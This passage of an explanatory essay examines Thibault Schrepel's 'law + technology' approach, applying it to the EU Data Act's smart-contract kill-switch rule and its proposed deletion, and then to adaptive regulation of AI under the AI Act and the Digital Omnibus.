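- **Upgrading.** Users deal with a "proxy" contract that passes their requests to another contract containing the actual instructions. Developers can later direct the proxy to a new set of instructions.

Solana's developers can similarly direct users to a new version of a program. The old version stays in place, so this is not termination in the ordinary sense.

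The study undermines the claim that kill switches are technically impossible on public blockchains. It also supports Schrepel's concern about contracts already in use, because developers generally cannot add a stopping mechanism to them later. However, Seneviratne compared the features of each platform and did not test whether switches work safely under attack, and a switch gives criminals a new target. Casolari and colleagues add that an upgradeable contract may let developers change its terms without the parties' knowledge, and that its extra complexity makes serious flaws more likely.

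### Alternatives to the kill switch

A kill switch can prevent further losses if somebody uses it in time, but it cannot recover money already lost. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for European law, offers a remedy called a reverse transaction, in which a new transaction returns what the original one transferred. Both transactions stay on the ledger, so the original record is unaltered.

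Reverse transactions would work well for a mistaken payment to an identifiable company, because a court could order the company to return the money. They would have done much less for The DAO's investors, because whoever controls the receiving account must send the money back, and an anonymous thief has no reason to do so. If a payment goes to an address that nobody controls, neither a kill switch nor a reverse transaction will recover it.

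Practical immutability is a principle for deciding when to use such tools. To turn it into law, legislators would have to define the exceptions. They might allow termination for a court order or a serious security flaw, but not because one party regrets the deal. Schrepel's objections of March 2023 set the order of priority but did not list the exceptions, which are the hardest part to draft.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Principles on Blockchain Technology, Smart Contracts and Consumer Protection* (2023) include another idea that suits Schrepel's approach well, a duty to code a cooling-off period for consumers who have a right of reflection or withdrawal. A program could hold the buyer's money until the period ends and refund it on request. Because cancellation would be one of the program's original functions, the contract could protect consumers and remain fully immutable. This would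 only help with problems that the law and the developer had foreseen, so it would not have stopped the attack on The DAO.

### The proposal to delete Article 36

On 19 November 2025, just over two months after the Data Act began to apply, the Commission proposed deleting Article 36. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended to simplify EU digital law.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives several reasons. The use of smart contracts for data sharing was still experimental, and no common standards had emerged. Companies feared that Article 36 might cover many other blockchain programs, and even ordinary software that automates access to data. National governments said they lacked the expertise to enforce the article. The document also reports strong criticism that built-in stop functions would weaken the immutability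 and decentralized control that public blockchains rely on, making these blockchains harder to build.

The proposal's legal text adds that the Data Act did not clearly define terms such as "robustness", and that vendors did not know how to assess their own compliance. Casolari and colleagues had warned in early 2023 that a robustness requirement was insufficient unless somebody specified how to achieve it, and they hoped that European standards would do so.

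Deletion has supporters outside the blockchain industry. In a March policy paper, the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, calls the provision impracticable. But the paper cites the Commission's own assessment, so its support is not independent evidence.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wants to keep the article. In *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, Benifei (2026) accepts that the article's legal uncertainty needs attention but argues that removing the article completely could leave a regulatory gap. He wants minimum safeguards to keep smart contracts used for data sharing secure, interoperable and controllable. The draft is meant for the committees that lead on the file and does not represent Parliament's position.

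Article 36 remains law in late 2026. Members of Parliament presented a first draft report on the package in July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's German news article *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text.

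### Does this vindicate Schrepel?

Schrepel raised one of the Commission's main concerns more than three years before it proposed deletion. The episode also supports his advice to involve programmers early. Developers could have told lawmakers during drafting that it may be impossible to add a switch to a contract already on a public blockchain.

The Commission's report does not confirm Schrepel's prediction that a kill switch would threaten the survival of smart contracts, since a rule can be vague, expensive and hard to enforce without destroying the technology it regulates. The rule had not applied long enough to show its effects, and the Commission admitted that it had no reliable estimate of the costs or savings. Its staff found few organizations with practical experience of smart contracts for data sharing, and described blockchain developers as the most vocal critics. The staff's evidence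 consisted mainly of people's expectations.

The law + technology approach does not recommend deleting Article 36 either. Deletion would preserve the benefits of immutability but would not provide another way to deal with a data-sharing contract that goes wrong. The Commission argues that the Data Act's broader safeguards would remain and that companies are better placed to develop technical solutions. That may be a sensible policy for an immature market, but it relies on companies to address the harm voluntarily.

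Schrepel currently lacks evidence for his prediction, but researchers could test it without waiting for another law. Ethereum allows both stoppable and unstoppable programs, so they could compare how many people use similar services of each kind and how much money they entrust to them. If users consistently avoided the stoppable programs, after allowing for differences in price, age and security, that would support his prediction.

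## Applying the approach to AI regulation

Schrepel published his working paper six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI is only one of the paper's examples. His work from 2025 and 2026 deals with AI regulation directly. It focuses less on which features of a technology a rule might destroy and more on whether lawmakers can correct the rule later.

### Facial recognition and model changes

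Even with better training data, facial recognition will make some mistakes. Schrepel would tolerate them in the search for trafficking victims if the software outperforms humans, but software that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make more about a particular group. Suppose police officers wrongly identify 100 people a year, 10 of whom belong to a minority. Software might cut the total to 60 but wrongly identify 30 people from the minority, three times as many as the officers did. It may also scan far more faces than officers could, so police might stop more innocent people even if the error rate fell.

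Schrepel's medical examples, such as AI that helps radiologists screen for breast cancer, are easier to accept because the patient who risks a wrong result also stands to gain from a better one. In a police search, trafficking victims benefit, while strangers who look like someone else are harmed by the mistakes. It would be fairer to test whether the system outperforms humans for each group it affects, and whether a person it wrongly identifies can get the mistake corrected quickly.

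EU lawmakers dealt with this case by regulating the technology's use. Article 5 of the AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it allows targeted searches for specific trafficking victims. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, also lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Both measures preserve the benefit without subjecting a minority to more errors.

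Schrepel is probably right that a duty to document every change to a machine-learning model would not make the model less useful. But developers change models constantly, and a complete log could make the few changes that matter hard to find. The AI Act has a narrower category, the "substantial modification". In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A log of only these changes would be cheaper to keep and easier to check. It would still record only what developers did, so regulators would need other data to learn whom the changes affected.

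### From protecting technology to revising law

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel argues that lawmakers cannot write AI rules broad enough to suit whatever the technology becomes. He instead proposes adaptive regulation, meaning laws that include procedures for their own revision and require regulators to monitor their effects. He published a longer study with the supporting data in 2026.

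The 2026 study appears to continue much of the 2022 paper's approach, although its main text does not use the "law + technology" label. Schrepel again relies on complexity science, and again wants regulators to measure how a law affects a technology and adjust the law accordingly. His earlier measures tracked a technology's survival, and he now adds indicators such as compliance costs, reported incidents and the number of companies entering a market.

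In 2022, Schrepel argued that lawmakers should preserve a technology's distinguishing feature. In the later work, lawmakers should instead keep fundamental rights and core definitions fixed, and let the more technical rules change with the technology. This suits AI better, because general-purpose models gain new abilities with each generation and it is hard to name one feature to protect. The survival argument is also of little use to AI regulators, since a European rule is unlikely to end the use of deep learning.

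Schrepel now also gives computer code a smaller role, mainly to carry information from companies to regulators rather than to enforce the law. This avoids much of Hildebrandt's objection to code-driven law, because officials and courts still decide what the rules mean.

### The study of eight EU laws

Schrepel examined eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024: the Data Governance Act, Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act (DSA), Digital Operational Resilience Act, Chips Act, Data Act, AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act. He assessed each against 14 criteria in four groups.

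| Group | What he looked for | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duties to collect data on the law's effects, in real time and in a form computers can process | About 75% of the laws require some data collection, but only the DSA has something like real-time monitoring |
| Triggers | Measurable indicators, fixed review dates and mandatory reviews | Most laws set review dates, usually every three to five years, but only the Chips Act and AI Act define clear indicators |
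| Means of change | The procedure, which parts can change, and whether rules can become looser as well as stricter | Lawmakers can reopen almost anything, but changing core provisions takes the full legislative process |
| Learning | Bodies that propose changes, consultation and impact assessments | Only the Commission can start a revision |

The AI Act does comparatively well. It requires yearly reviews of its bans and its list of high-risk uses. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, can recommend amendments, but the Commission decides whether to act on them.

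The study measures what the laws provide for on paper, not whether regulators use these mechanisms or whether laws with more of them work better. The finding about the Commission is also weak evidence about these eight laws in particular, because the EU treaties generally allow only the Commission to propose legislation. And the EU can revise a law without waiting for a scheduled review. The Data Act's review is due by 2028, but the Commission proposed deleting the law's smart-contract rules in 2025.

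### Four principles for adaptive law

Schrepel's first principle is to separate the stable parts of a law from the parts that officials can change quickly. In the AI Act, the protection of fundamental rights would stay in the main text, while technical thresholds could change by delegated act, which lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative process. Article 51 already lets the Commission adjust the computing-power threshold used to identify the most capable models this way, although Schrepel writes in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that delegated acts can change only the Act's annexes. That threshold helps determine which companies face the strictest duties, so even a technical change to it can be politically important.

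Schrepel also wants regulators to monitor high-risk AI continuously. Providers would give national regulators a direct software connection to data on performance, incidents and how results differ between groups. For facial recognition, this could reveal differences in error rates between groups that an overall average would not show. Schrepel accepts that collecting the data would be a disproportionate burden if regulators could not process it, so the proposal depends on their having the staff and systems to do so.

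Under the third principle, more actors could trigger a review. For example, member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one if they thought the AI Act was failing. Reviews would also start automatically when an indicator, such as the number of harmful incidents, crossed a set threshold. These figures could be misleading, since reported incidents may rise simply because more people use AI or report problems. Companies would also supply much of the data, so they could influence when a review begins.

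The last principle is institutional memory. The bodies that oversee the AI Act would keep a public record of each change to the rules, the evidence behind it and the reasons for it. A new coordination board would connect the Commission's AI Office with the bodies responsible for online platforms and financial technology, to help them spot conflicts between their rules. Institutional memory is the least controversial of the four principles, but the public record would help only if someone with the power to change the law read it.

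### Did ChatGPT break the AI Act?

Schrepel's main evidence that broad wording is not enough is the history of the AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can help with a medical diagnosis, write a story or produce code. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and Schrepel argues that this worked only because they had not yet adopted the Act.

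*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives a different account. It addresses critics of the EU in general and does not name Schrepel. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He says the institute and others warned about the gap in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating general-purpose AI separately that November, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. Parliament proposed a tiered system in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final version in December. Uuk contributed to these provisions, so he has an interest in defending them, but the sequence of events does not depend on his opinion of the result.

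This chronology undermines Schrepel's use of the episode as proof that nobody can anticipate such changes. Some people anticipated this one, although it took ChatGPT to make the problem politically urgent. Schrepel's point about timing is stronger, because the redesign took about two years while the bill could still be changed, and after adoption it would have required a new amending law.

Uuk also points to ways to update how the Act is applied without amending it. The AI Office convened nearly a thousand stakeholders to draft a code of practice that general-purpose AI providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It can clarify existing duties but could not have added the missing chapter.

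### Can the Commission remove high-risk uses?

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* also wrongly states that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, but not remove them. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a system by delegated act if the system no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and its removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

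A more modest version of Schrepel's criticism is sound, since removing a use from Annex III may be harder than adding one. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area the annex already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. But a strict reading of the second condition for removal could prevent it whenever the Act's duties still provide some protection.

Article 7 also comes close to the law + technology approach. When the Commission assesses a system's risk, it must consider how likely the system is to benefit individuals or society, and by how much.

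### Why a pause would not be enough

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the AI Act. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, Schrepel agrees that the Act has serious problems but argues that a pause would not make it less rigid. He wants lawmakers to require better data on the Act's effects and to set thresholds that would trigger a revision, such as a certain level of compliance costs for small companies.

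The EU then adopted a delay and several substantive changes through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

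Lawmakers made other changes more directly in response to experience. They banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with defined exceptions and limits on providers' responsibility. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff in using AI, and gave all small and medium-sized companies a simplified quality-management option that only the smallest had before.

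Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought time. Raposo mainly objects to overregulation and Schrepel to the inability to learn, but the delay partly supports both criticisms. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. The delay also covers Article 7, so the Commission's power to revise the high-risk list will not apply until December 2027.

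The new bans, however, show that lawmakers can use the ordinary legislative process to prohibit a harm that has spread since they adopted the Act. The whole amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature, which weakens Schrepel's claim that this process takes years. But an approaching deadline put unusual pressure on the negotiators, and most of the changes were much smaller than the redesign that followed ChatGPT.

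### Predictability, small firms and missing innovation

If rules can change often, companies may not know what they will have to do. Schrepel replies that rules can change and still provide legal certainty, as long as people know their obligations. If the triggers and procedures for reviewing rules were published, companies could see when a review was coming. They still could not predict its result, which matters to a company that needs several years to develop a medical device.

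The EU faced this trade-off in the Omnibus. The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk rules after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they were not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules will begin to apply even if the standards are late again.

Frequent changes could also burden small companies, which often have no legal department. Schrepel answers that outdated rules are expensive too, and that lawmakers can offer exemptions, simpler forms and longer transition periods. He adds that adaptive rules can become looser when evidence shows they are unnecessary, whereas lawmakers rarely relax conventional ones. He gives no figures comparing the costs, and the Omnibus shows that conventional legislation can also reduce burdens on small companies.

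Some critics would prefer the EU to wait until a new technology's effects are clearer before regulating it. Schrepel takes this seriously and notes that the EU adopted the AI Act less than two years after general-purpose models became commercially important. He answers that the EU will regulate anyway, so it should at least be able to correct its mistakes. But the promise of later correction could encourage lawmakers to adopt rules before they have enough evidence.

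Regulators cannot count the companies and products that a rule prevented. Schrepel suggests comparing countries with different rules, surveying entrepreneurs about abandoned projects, and testing products in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies work under supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules. He admits that these methods give incomplete evidence. Countries also differ in funding and talent, for example, and entrepreneurs may blame regulation for projects that would have failed anyway.

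The benefits of regulation are also hard to see, because the harms a rule prevents never occur. If incidents fall after a safety rule takes effect, regulators might conclude that the rule is unnecessary and relax it, even though it is working.

### When learning comes too late

Learning from a law's effects works best when mistakes are small and reversible. If an AI system helps someone cause mass deaths, a review afterwards may prevent another disaster, but it cannot reverse the deaths. Article 7 of the EU AI Act addresses this problem on a smaller scale by barring the Commission from treating damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible when it assesses an AI system's outcomes.

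Schrepel proposes an emergency trigger that would let officials revise the rules through a faster procedure, without waiting for a scheduled review, if a new technology transforms a market or a regulatory failure creates an immediate risk. This could help if the first signs of danger appeared before the worst harm. But Schrepel does not specify who would declare an emergency, how quickly they would have to act, or whether they could stop the use of a system in the meantime. He also wants lawmakers to define the emergencies in advance, which is difficult if AI develops as unpredictably as he says.

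Schrepel makes a more useful suggestion in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), which is to let technical bodies start a review when they detect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A review could begin before anyone was hurt, for example when tests showed that a model could help carry out a cyberattack. This would work only if regulators saw the test results early enough, but in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the rules generally do not cover research, testing or development before a company places a system or model on the market.

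The AI Act already provides some precautionary powers. Uuk notes that providers of the most capable models must test them for dangerous behavior, and that a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand safety measures or have a general-purpose model removed from the market. For irreversible harms, these powers matter more than a faster review because officials can use them without waiting for the rules to change.
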